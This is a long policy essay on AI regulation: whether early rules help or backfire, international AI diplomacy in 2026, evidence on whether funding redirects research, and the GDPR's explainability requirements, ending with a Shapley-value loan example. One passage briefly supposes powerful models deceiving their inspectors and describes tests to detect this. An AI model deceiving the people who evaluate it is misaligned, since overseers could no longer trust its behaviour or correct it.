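In the first, Alice works on a company's safety team and suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that the standard tests missed. A federal agency is holding up the launch because the model has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Congress passed the agency's rules before the invention that worries Alice existed. She has spent two months looking for the danger without finding it, and her manager orders her to work only on the agency's complaint or lose her job.

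In the second story, a small group wants computing power for a harmless interpretability experiment. The agency approves far larger requests from AI companies and defence contractors but refuses this one, because its forms suit the organisations it already knows. In the third, a frightening film leads the United States to ban most AI work. Researchers move to other countries, and within one to four years AI is as advanced as before, but it is now developed in places that care less about safety. In the fourth, a licensing law outlaws powerful open-source models. Everyone must then buy AI from a few large companies, and three of them grow until they make more than half of the country's manufactured goods.

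The author offers the stories as patterns rather than forecasts, and some of them rule out others. But the author strongly expects more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes. The author gives little real-world support, only brief mentions of the review boards that approve research on human subjects and of American environmental law, which exempts some oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable ones.

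Alice's story is the most believable, since it requires only that laws change more slowly than AI and that safety staff have limited time. It also suggests the best reply, which is that compliance displaces safety work only if a company would otherwise have funded it. Alice's manager has been shielding her from his own boss, who grew impatient after three weeks. Without the law, the company would probably have released the model sooner and moved her to other work. The law might have protected Alice if Congress had written it to address the right danger. The stories about bans and licences do not apply to lighter measures, such as reporting duties.

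Early campaigns also do political harm, even when they fail. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024), a doctoral researcher and policy specialist, looked back on two years of safety advocates' attempts to use the attention that followed ChatGPT. Leicht thought the advocates had damaged their chances of passing stronger laws later.

Advocates had to describe vivid dangers to win support for strict rules. They usually added careful qualifications, but politicians remembered only the frightening parts. Some concluded that AI would soon help people make dangerous pathogens. When evidence then suggested that the current risk was limited, the advocates lost credibility, and officials might be slower to believe a better-founded warning. It is also hard to win support for rules against future risks because they immediately create paperwork for companies but don't visibly improve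 anyone's life.

The campaigns also made enemies. In Europe, safety advocates helped rescue the whole AI Act because they wanted its provisions on general-purpose models, and so became associated with many unpopular parts of it. In California, SB 1047 brought together opponents who can now organise faster next time. Leicht would have preferred advocates to spend those years building and protecting AI safety institutes, which met far less resistance.

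Events in California have since gone better than this argument predicts. SB 53 became law the year after the veto of SB 1047, and Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, described the passage of SB 53 as much less controversial. He said he supported it partly because AI models had improved and partly because he had reached an understanding with the people behind the earlier bill. The failed campaign may therefore have helped produce SB 53, but the new law is narrower and requires less of companies, so its passage does not show that a stricter bill would pass. Leicht also conceded that his argument weakens if dangers appear suddenly, because advocates would then have no better moment to wait for.

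### Rules that would come anyway

If governments will regulate AI heavily anyway, persuading them to start early achieves less than it seems to. Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, argued that many stories about AI disaster rely on an "inattentive humanity" that ignores the danger until it is too late. He thought events had already disproved this assumption. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held a summit, and leading scientists had publicly warned of extinction while AI was still fairly harmless and had little economic effect.

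Barnett expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI became more capable. He reasoned that people think ahead and often listen to experts, that AI would improve visibly over years rather than overnight, and that people naturally want to stay alive. He gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models before 2035. An inspector might, for example, test a model in a simulated environment, or alter its weights and then question it.

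Events outside the United States give some support to the idea that AI rules can arise without pressure from people worried about extinction. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and China regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes soon afterwards, when few officials in either place were discussing extinction. But those rules mostly addressed other harms. Concern about catastrophe influenced Biden's order more clearly, and advocates had worked hard to raise it with officials. Barnett attributed the new attention mainly to recent advances in language models. The effects of advocacy and technical progress are difficult to separate, because advocates can cite an impressive model when making their case.

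Governments have not steadily tightened AI rules since 2023. President Trump revoked the executive order that Barnett had treated as a clear sign of tightening. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online supplement to the AI extinction risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, judged that as of August 2025 governments had produced nothing close to a serious response. In Media Tech Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of Canada's AI strategy task force recalled being one of only four people out of thirty who focused on safety, while the others had come to discuss growth.

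Attention then rose sharply. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That increase fits Barnett's expectation over the whole period, but not his picture of rules that grow steadily stricter. It is also easier to give a speech than to make rules. His forecast still has eight years to run, and a swing back towards safety could prove it right. The swings matter more if dangerous AI arrives soon, because the most capable systems might appear while governments are paying little attention.

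Even if Barnett is right that rules will come without a push from safety advocates, early work on their content is still useful, and he accepts this. He told advocates to spend less effort on making regulation happen and more on making it good. As a warning, he cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 to protect copyright on the internet. The law made it illegal to get around digital locks, even for people who did not go on to infringe copyright. Critics argue that this discouraged research on cryptography around the world and left computer systems less secure. Ball fears just this kind of badly drafted technology law with lasting side effects.

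### Agreements that wait for incentives

Barnett's argument is weaker between countries, since no world legislature can impose a rule on an unwilling government. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that national interests make it nearly impossible to set up meaningful international rules before advanced AI arrives. He expects agreements only afterwards, as narrow, hurried reactions to particular events.

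Leicht's model is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. After the First World War, the victors kept competing to build warships. The race was damaging their economies, but for years reasonable arguments for stopping it had no effect. He argues that the race stopped only when political incentives changed. Britain could no longer afford to continue, and the United States had little need for more naval power. The two governments could then sign a treaty that halted the race for a time.

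On this view, a diplomat who arrived with a perfect treaty in 1919 would have achieved nothing. But the same draft might still have been useful in 1922. Changed incentives can explain why governments wanted an agreement that year, but not which limits they chose or how good those limits were. One treaty is also weak evidence for a general rule, and there are counterexamples. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any country had stationed one there. Leicht could answer that neither superpower much wanted to put them there, which would again make incentives decisive.

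Leicht sees three obstacles for AI. First, the United States builds most frontier models and can regulate them at home, so it needs little from other countries. Second, governments disagree about how important AI is. Leicht noticed that when the Biden administration proposed three tiers of access to advanced chips, countries in the lower tiers hardly tried to bargain. Third, AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. European officials began the AI Act as a technical law on consumer products, but had to reopen settled compromises once AI became a matter for heads of government.

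A promise about AI training is also harder to verify than the number of battleships in a harbour. Inspectors might need access to a company's model weights or to records of where its chips are, and both the United States and China now treat such things as strategic secrets.

Leicht still wants experts to prepare short, separable proposals that leaders could adopt quickly in a crisis. His model is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and won the support of both China and Russia, although it did not last. He also cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because angry politicians ignored the experts and made a settlement that helped ruin Germany. He therefore agrees with supporters of early action that a text prepared in advance can matter in a crisis.

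### The declarations of autumn 2026

Leicht's essay predates a busy autumn of AI diplomacy, which offers a partial test of it.

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six governments. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, including Britain and Japan. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not.

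The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results. Developers promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. Many of the other commitments are tentative. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with serious incidents. The published texts also differ on "verification", which appears among the urgent priorities in the Dutch text and in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but not in the Canadian text. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth.

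This is roughly what Leicht would expect from countries that do not control the leading developers. It is more surprising that two of those developers signed anyway. The drafters also cited earlier declarations as groundwork, including the Hiroshima process and companies' safety commitments at the Seoul summit. Weak early texts can therefore serve as starting points for later ones, though here the later text is also weak.

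The United States and China dealt with each other directly at a Washington summit in September, where President Xi called for safeguards and President Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). The two leaders still agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The same talks covered tariffs on $30 billion of goods and Chinese purchases of American coal (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). This closely fits Leicht's earlier claim that the United States would accept little beyond bilateral deal-making.

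After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. A year earlier, Ball had described human oversight of military AI as the easiest subject for international agreement, since most joint statements already mentioned it. Getting either country to let the other check its compliance will be harder.

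The United Nations is attempting something closer to what Leicht thinks impossible. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested beginning with safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so a successor will have to do most of the work of persuading governments.

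So far, Leicht has been mostly right about the form of these agreements. None gives inspectors the right to enter laboratories in the United States or China. The safety channel is the best evidence against him, because the two governments created it before any disaster on the scale he had in mind. He could reply that their incentives had already changed because AI had become much more powerful. The industry shows signs of a similar change. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of leading Western laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development.

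That reply makes the theory impossible to refute if any agreement counts as proof that incentives had changed. Leicht partly avoids this problem by listing in advance the events likely to change them, such as catastrophic misuse, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors, or an arms race that becomes too expensive. He would be wrong if the United States and China accepted inspections before any of these occurred. If November 2027 passes without a UN framework, or with one that both countries ignore, his case will be stronger.

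### The facts in dispute

Supporters and critics of early rules disagree about values less than about these questions of fact:

- Do early AI rules usually survive, and do bad ones survive longer than good ones?
- When a rule fails or a legislature repeals it, do its definitions and thresholds reappear in later laws?
- Does the work of complying with rules replace safety work that companies would otherwise have done?
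- Do governments tighten AI rules as the dangers grow, even without organised pressure?
- Will dangerous abilities appear gradually enough for governments to see them and respond?
- When leaders negotiate in a crisis, do they use proposals and institutions that already exist?

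## Whether policy changes what researchers work on

Funding's long-term effect on AI depends on whether researchers change what they work on when a policy changes the rewards, and whether that change lasts. Economists who have studied these questions in energy and medicine have found that researchers respond to money, sometimes within a year or two, but the evidence on whether the shift lasts is mixed.

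### Two lines of research

Much of this work uses the economic theory of directed technical change, developed largely by Daron Acemoglu. In this theory, companies and researchers choose the line of work with the higher expected reward, and past results make further work in the same line more productive. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2012) applies the theory to cars. A company that has spent decades on petrol engines has more knowledge to build on, so it usually earns more by improving them than by starting on electric motors.

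Suppose that AI researchers can work on capability or safety, and that a result in either field pays the same. Capability researchers have 4 units of past results to build on, safety researchers have 1, and the number of results a researcher produces in a year is proportional to those units. Capability work then pays four times as much per year, and anyone who cares only about pay chooses it. A government would have to more than quadruple the pay for a safety result to get these researchers to switch. If it only tripled the pay, none of them would. In practice, some would switch, because researchers have different skills and care about things other than money.

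Now suppose the subsidy is large enough that everyone moves to safety. If the safety stock starts at 1 and grows by 50 per cent a year, it reaches about 3.4 after three years and passes 4 during the fourth. Safety then pays better even without the subsidy, so the subsidy can lapse and researchers will stay. In this most hopeful version of the funding channel, a few years of public money permanently change the direction of research.

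The example depends on the capability stock staying at 4, which happens only because everyone has stopped working on capability. A government that funds safety research does not stop companies from paying for capability research. If the capability stock grows by 25 per cent a year, safety overtakes it in the eighth year instead of the fourth. At 40 per cent, safety takes about twenty years to catch up. At 50 per cent, the ratio stays at four to one and the subsidy can never end. If capability grows faster than safety, the necessary subsidy rises every year.

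The theory also makes different predictions for AI than for cars. Aghion and colleagues point out that this kind of path dependence requires buyers to see the two products as substitutes. Someone who buys an electric car usually doesn't also need a petrol one, but a company adds a safety method to a capable model rather than selling it as an alternative. Progress in capability may therefore increase demand for safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recounts a 2021 warning from a US commission on AI that leaders will not adopt systems that behave unpredictably. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to fund some safety research themselves. They have less reason to study rare dangers that customers never notice, so public money would add most to research on those dangers.

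Safety and capability research also share results. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued, in support of funding, that a better science of explainability would help developers build more capable systems. This implies that money for safety can also advance capabilities.

### Energy prices and patents

The oil crises of the 1970s gave economists a good opportunity to see how quickly inventors respond to incentives. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 and measured those in each energy technology as a share of all successful domestic applications, so that a general rise in patenting would not look like a response to energy prices. Popp also accounted for how useful earlier inventions were to later inventors, judged by how often later patents cited them.

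*Lessons From Patents* (Popp 2003), a later review, reports that a 10 per cent rise in energy prices eventually increased patenting in eleven technologies by about 3.5 per cent, with more than half of the increase coming within five years. Solar patenting responded much faster. Inventors applied for 10 of the solar patents in the data in 1972, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975.

Patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, even though energy prices rose until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, because the more inventors discovered, the harder it became to improve on earlier work. In the 1999 draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp adds that some of the first wave probably consisted of existing ideas that became worth selling once prices were high. A new fund for AI safety might have a similar early success with ideas that researchers already had.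 The steady 50 per cent growth in the two-line example would then be too optimistic, because a larger stock of results helps only while there are still good problems that researchers can solve.

Aghion and colleagues found stronger evidence of a lasting effect. They studied 3,423 companies and individuals that patented car technology between 1965 and 2005. To leave out trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States. Fuel prices differ between countries mainly because of tax, and car makers sell in different countries, so a tax rise in one country affects some companies much more than others. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of fuel prices from worldwide trends.

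A 10 per cent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 per cent more patents on clean technology, such as electric and hybrid cars, and about 6 per cent fewer on petrol and diesel engines. With an alternative statistical method, the effect on clean patents was smaller and could have been due to chance, but Aghion and colleagues doubt that the method's assumptions suit their data. The journal version of *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (2016) reports the same general pattern.

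Past work mattered too. A company with a 10 per cent larger stock of its own clean inventions later produced about 3 per cent more of them. A 10 per cent larger stock of engine inventions went with 5.6 per cent more engine patents but only 1.4 per cent more clean ones. Companies also produced more clean patents in places where other firms' inventors had already produced many.

Aghion and colleagues then ran simulations of the future, which they describe as a rough exploration rather than a forecast. If fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level, the stock of clean inventions would not overtake the stock of engine inventions until well after 2030. A permanent worldwide price rise of 40 per cent in 2006 would bring this forward to 2020. The same rise achieved much less when they removed the effect of past inventions from the simulation. Path dependence therefore made the early price rise more effective,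 as in the two-line example, but the rise still had to be large and last well over a decade.

Government research subsidies for clean technology had no significant effect on clean patents. They were associated with more patents on fuel efficiency, and most of the subsidies were for energy efficiency. Governments seem to have got more of the research they mainly paid for, without shifting companies towards the more radical alternative.

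This evidence from cars supports some AI policies better than others. A fuel tax makes the unwanted product more expensive for everyone who uses it, and the closest equivalent in AI is legal liability for harm, which Brown, Winter and Bullock all favour. A grant programme for safety research resembles the subsidies that had no measurable effect on clean cars. But liability is a weaker incentive than a fuel tax, because drivers pay the tax every time they fill up, while a developer may never face a claim for a rare disaster, or may go bankrupt before paying it. Companies also plan research around the rules they expect when the product goes on sale, so a rule they expect the next government to repeal will probably change little.

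A policy can also increase research without improving the results that matter. Before 1990, US law required most new coal-fired power plants to fit scrubbers that removed 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Popp found that inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing pollution, because a plant gained nothing by exceeding 90 per cent. The Clean Air Act of 1990 required larger cuts but let companies choose how to make them, including by trading permits. Inventors then patented fewer scrubber improvements, but the ones they did patent helped scrubbers remove more pollution. In 1995, power plants installed 11 scrubbers that removed at least 95 per cent of the sulphur dioxide.

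The old rule would look better if patent counts were the only measure. AI policy carries the same risk, because a law that requires a fixed set of safety tests gives companies a reason to fund cheaper ways of passing them, even if the tests miss the dangers that matter.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Most public support for AI safety research comes as grants, so evidence on grants is more relevant than evidence on prices. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, lets many scientists propose their own topics. It also issues calls for research on narrow subjects such as children's brain tumours, and typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each call. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) describes a study of what these calls achieve.

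Winners probably had better proposals than losers to begin with, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Myers got around this by using a quirk of the NIH system, explained in an online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*. Expert panels organised by scientific field judge the quality of proposals, but the proposals compete for money within institutes that mostly cover particular diseases. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances of funding because one institute has less money that year.

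Applicants who won funding published more than equally good applicants who did not, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years.

Myers also estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change subject, based on which scientists applied to each call, how much it offered and how far it was from their earlier work. A scientist would want about $4 million to change their research by 30 per cent, a common shift in the data. None of the NIH's usual grants pays that much. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that even a small change of direction costs an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funds. The American Economic Association says researchers generally like to "stay in their lane".

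In the published paper, *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) is less pessimistic about value for money because more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Even if the change in research is temporary, the resulting papers remain available, but whether four or five years of extra work is enough for AI safety depends on when advanced AI arrives.

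The two-line example can explain why the results for cars and medicine differ. Fuel taxes stayed in place while companies built up knowledge of clean technology. An NIH grant ends after a few years, and if the scientist's old subject is still more rewarding then, the theory predicts that they will go back to it. A small, short grant programme should therefore produce useful papers without changing the field's direction much.

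AI safety may be easier to enter than a new area of medicine. Biomedical scientists train for many years, and Myers thinks their specialisation helps explain the high cost of switching. A doctoral student who has not yet chosen a subject has much less to give up. Myers also noted that hardly any major funder pays scientists simply to change focus, so nobody knows how well such a grant would work.

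### Public money for AI safety

The clearest recent attempt to change what AI researchers study is the UK's Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced it as a fund of over £15 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that new partners had raised the total to over £27 million by February 2026, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, Anthropic, several charities and bodies linked to the Canadian and Australian governments also contributed, so British taxpayers paid only part of the total.

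The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields that included mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Some winners seem to be staying close to their existing work, as Myers would predict. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will try to make AI training more predictable with a method Silverstein had already helped develop. This may be a sensible use of the money, since it applies existing skills to a new problem without paying for a complete change of career.

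If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, they would receive an average of £450,000 each. That is about $600,000 at the exchange rate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, or roughly a seventh of what Myers estimated for a 30 per cent change of subject. The comparison is loose because mathematicians don't have the expense of a biology laboratory.

Other British programmes vary widely in size. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund has £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most, for protecting systems such as hospitals and financial markets. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds speculative research, announced £59 million for its Safeguarded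 AI programme, which seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in interpretability, methods of controlling AI, and robustness. It recommended a programme led by DARPA, the military research agency that had earlier funded work on explainable AI, but did not specify a budget. It also proposed making these subjects priorities in the next national plan for AI research.

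The Federation of American Scientists' memo describes how such a priority could lead to research. The White House budget office tells agencies to follow the national plan, the agencies include the subject in their budget requests, Congress decides how much to give them, and only then can they invite proposals. Funding can be lost at any of these steps. The memo notes that the 2019 national plan and the 2021 commission had already recommended more federal spending on interpretability, and that the problems they described had changed relatively little.

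The Center for AI Policy gives firmer figures for the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that provides academics with computing power. The federal government put in $30 million, Microsoft added $20 million in computing credits, and Nvidia offered support worth $30 million. The programme's first priorities included health and the environment as well as safe and trustworthy AI, so only part of the total counts as support for safety research.

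These sums are small beside what companies spend on AI. The entire Alignment Project is worth about a third of $100 million, the training cost above which SB 1047 would have covered a model. Meta reported roughly $70 billion of capital spending for 2025, much of it on data centres and servers. Capital spending is different from research salaries, but the gap is so large that public grants cannot plausibly change the relative rewards for the industry as a whole. They can matter to academics, for whom £450,000 is a substantial grant.

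A better comparison would be with what AI companies spend on safety research, but they rarely publish that figure. The Center for AI Policy argued that companies have the resources to improve explainability but prefer to develop "shiny products", and that universities have the right incentives but lack computing power. But these companies have produced important interpretability research, as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges in its memo.

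Nobody can work out how much difference public money makes without knowing what companies would have done without it. If OpenAI would otherwise have spent its £5.6 million on its own safety staff, its contribution moved money between researchers without adding to the total. That could still be useful, because outside researchers are freer to publish results that embarrass a developer.

### Money announced and money spent

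Announcements also make public support look larger and earlier than it is. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project began in July 2025, but the institute did not name its first 60 projects until February 2026, when it said applications for another round would open that summer. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

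Even after a grant is awarded, the money takes time to be spent. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* says that the Challenge Fund normally pays researchers monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. A project that starts late or stops early will cost less than its announced value. Announced values can also overstate spending on computing credits, because a company can value credits at the price it charges customers, which may be well above what it costs to provide the computing. Credits that a researcher never uses cost the company almost nothing.

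The most useful figure for the funding channel would be the number of extra years of safety work the money pays for. No announcement gives that number, and even the amount actually spent would only be a starting point for estimating it.

### How to find out

Comparing researchers just above and just below a funding cut-off could show whether AI safety grants change careers. A funder scores proposals, ranks them and pays for the best until the money runs out, so the last proposal funded is usually about as good as the first one rejected. If researchers just above the cut-off are still working on safety years later and those just below it are not, the grant is the most likely reason.

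Researchers could do a study of this kind with applicants to the Alignment Project. They could follow the 60 winners alongside the applicants behind the 41 shortlisted proposals that were not funded. They would need the institute's scores, each applicant's earlier publications, and a record of what everyone worked on for several years after the grants ended.

The numbers are small, however. Suppose that 16 of the 20 applicants just above the line still worked on safety after the grants ended, compared with 12 of the 20 just below. That difference would be important, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Adding applicants from the institute's other programmes would help. A lottery among proposals of nearly equal quality would also help, because nobody could then suspect the panel of picking the more committed researchers.

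Some unsuccessful applicants will find money elsewhere. The comparison would still correctly measure what this grant added, but it would underestimate the effect of funding in general. The institute's staff also helped all the shortlisted applicants improve their plans, which may have encouraged some of those who were rejected to continue.

A cut-off study would also miss people who became interested in safety because the fund existed, since they could be on either side of the cut-off. Comparing applicants' publications before and after the call would give some idea of how many there were. Measuring the effect on companies would require other data, such as figures for their own safety research before and after a new liability law.

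If AI grants follow the pattern that Myers found in medicine, the difference between winners and losers will take four or five years to fade. A study of the first Alignment Project grants therefore could not show much about lasting effects before about 2031.

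## Whether explainability requirements produced useful research

The Alignment Project is too recent to judge, but Europe's rules on explaining automated decisions have had ten years to affect research. They are part of the GDPR, the privacy law the EU adopted in April 2016. Computer scientists have since published hundreds of papers on explainability, which means giving people understandable reasons for an AI system's output. If the law caused much of this work, and the work later helped engineers understand frontier models, that would be the best evidence so far for the funding channel.

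### What EU law requires

Under Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR, an organisation that makes automated decisions about people must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them what consequences to expect. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the organisation obtains the data, and Article 15 applies when someone asks about it later. Article 22 protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person has consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the outcome.

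The word "explanation" appears in none of these four articles. Only recital 71, in the preamble, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", and recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. This started a long argument among scholars, which *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) recounts. In 2017, Goodman and Flaxman argued that the GDPR did create a right to explanation. Wachter and colleagues replied that it guaranteed only general information about how a system works. Under Wachter's reading, a lender could comply by telling everyone that it considers income and address, whereas under Goodman and Flaxman's it would have to tell a particular applicant that their address had lowered their score.

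A dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract settled the matter. An Austrian phone company refused a customer because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. When she asked for reasons, the agency gave her a score showing very good credit, which could not explain the refusal. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose the customer's data, the formula and the value it gave to each factor. The expert also wanted it to disclose a year's worth of other scores so that the customer could check the answer.

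In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation". The organisation must explain, briefly and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty. If the organisation objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the matter can go to closed proceedings, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Credit agencies cannot avoid this duty on the grounds that someone else refused the customer. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling that a score itself counts as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it.

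From 2 August 2026, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system and they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even if a human makes the final choice, but not where other EU law already provides the same right.

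It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says that the EU's 2026 amendments postponed the rules for classifying AI systems as high-risk. For lending, hiring and similar uses, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. The amendments did not mention Article 86, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says that duties they do not address keep their original dates. The right to an explanation of decisions by high-risk systems therefore seems to apply before the rules that define those systems.

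The gap may last much longer for older software. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, appears to exempt high-risk systems already in use in December 2027 unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but a private lender could avoid Article 86 by keeping its old model. The GDPR would still apply to the lender, but it may change as well. Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August.

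Scientists and companies therefore worked on explainability for nine years without knowing exactly what the GDPR required.

### What the paper counts can prove

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues searched the titles of papers at twelve major computer science conferences for words such as "explain" and "interpret". They found 361 relevant papers from 2014 to 2020. Only eight came from 2014 and 2015, but the number rose steadily from 2016 and jumped in 2018.

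These dates fit both the GDPR and DARPA's Explainable AI programme. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. DARPA invited proposals in 2016 and its research teams began work in 2017, so their first results would have reached conferences at about the time of the jump. Deep learning was also spreading in those years. It produces models with millions of adjustable numbers whose meaning even the builders don't know, so researchers had a reason to study explanation without any law or grant.

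Some evidence counts against the law as the main cause. LIME, one of the best-known explanation methods, appeared in February 2016, two months before the EU adopted the GDPR, although its inventors could have known that the law was coming. Stronger evidence is that Europeans had had a right to know the logic behind automated decisions since 1995, under the directive that the GDPR replaced, yet Nauta and colleagues found only eight papers for 2014 and 2015 together.

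The old right may have had little effect because most companies used models that were simple enough to explain. A duty to give reasons burdens only companies that want to use models they cannot explain. If that is why the old right had little effect, the law and deep learning may have jointly caused the boom in explainability research, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to either one alone.

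The count may also exaggerate the growth. Popp measured energy patents as a share of all patents, but Nauta and colleagues counted papers at a time when AI conferences were growing quickly. They also suggest that earlier researchers may have used other words for the subject. Chung and colleagues cite Nauta and colleagues' data to claim that research grew exponentially, but the data show exponential growth only at some conferences.

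A better test would compare research the law affected with research it did not. The GDPR covers decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, but not models that predict when a turbine will fail. Suppose that after 2016, papers on explaining decisions about people increased eightfold and papers on explaining predictions about machines increased fivefold. Deep learning would have encouraged both kinds of work, so the extra growth in papers about people would be a rough measure of the law's effect. Repeating the comparison without papers that acknowledged DARPA's support would show whether the difference depended on DARPA's funding.

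Someone could begin this work now, because Nauta and colleagues have published a list of the 312 papers that introduced a new method, sorted by type of data and type of explanation. A method invented for loans may also work for turbines, so the comparison could miss part of the law's effect. It could also overstate that effect, because controversies over bias drew researchers towards decisions about people in the same years. For example, critics accused COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, of racial bias.

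Most of the methods in the papers explain a single prediction rather than the model as a whole. That does suit the GDPR, since a rejected applicant wants to know about a single decision. But a single prediction is also easier to explain, so researchers might have started there anyway.

### How a correct explanation can hide a factor

The most common type of explanation in these papers scores each input by its influence on the result. Many of the methods are post-hoc, meaning engineers train a model and then use a separate technique to explain its outputs. A popular technique uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members.

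Consider a model that gives loan applicants a score between 0 and 1 and uses only their income and postcode. For one applicant, the score varies with the information that the model receives:

| Information given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Income only | 0.7 |
| Postcode only | 0.4 |
| Income and postcode | 0.8 |

A factor's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the score across all possible orders of adding the factors. If income comes first, it raises the score from 0.5 to 0.7, and postcode then raises it to 0.8. If postcode comes first, it lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4, and income then raises it to 0.8. Income's Shapley value is therefore 0.3, the average of 0.2 and 0.4, and postcode's is 0, the average of 0.1 and -0.1. The two values add up to 0.3, the difference between the starting and final scores.

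The applicant would read that income accounted for the whole result and postcode for none of it. But postcode raised the score by 0.1 when the model already had the income, and lowered it by 0.1 when it didn't. Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.75. On income alone, this applicant would have scored 0.7 and been rejected, so postcode decided the outcome even though its Shapley value is zero. If the city's postcodes closely follow ethnic lines, a regulator would most want to know that postcode decided the outcome, and the explanation leaves that out.

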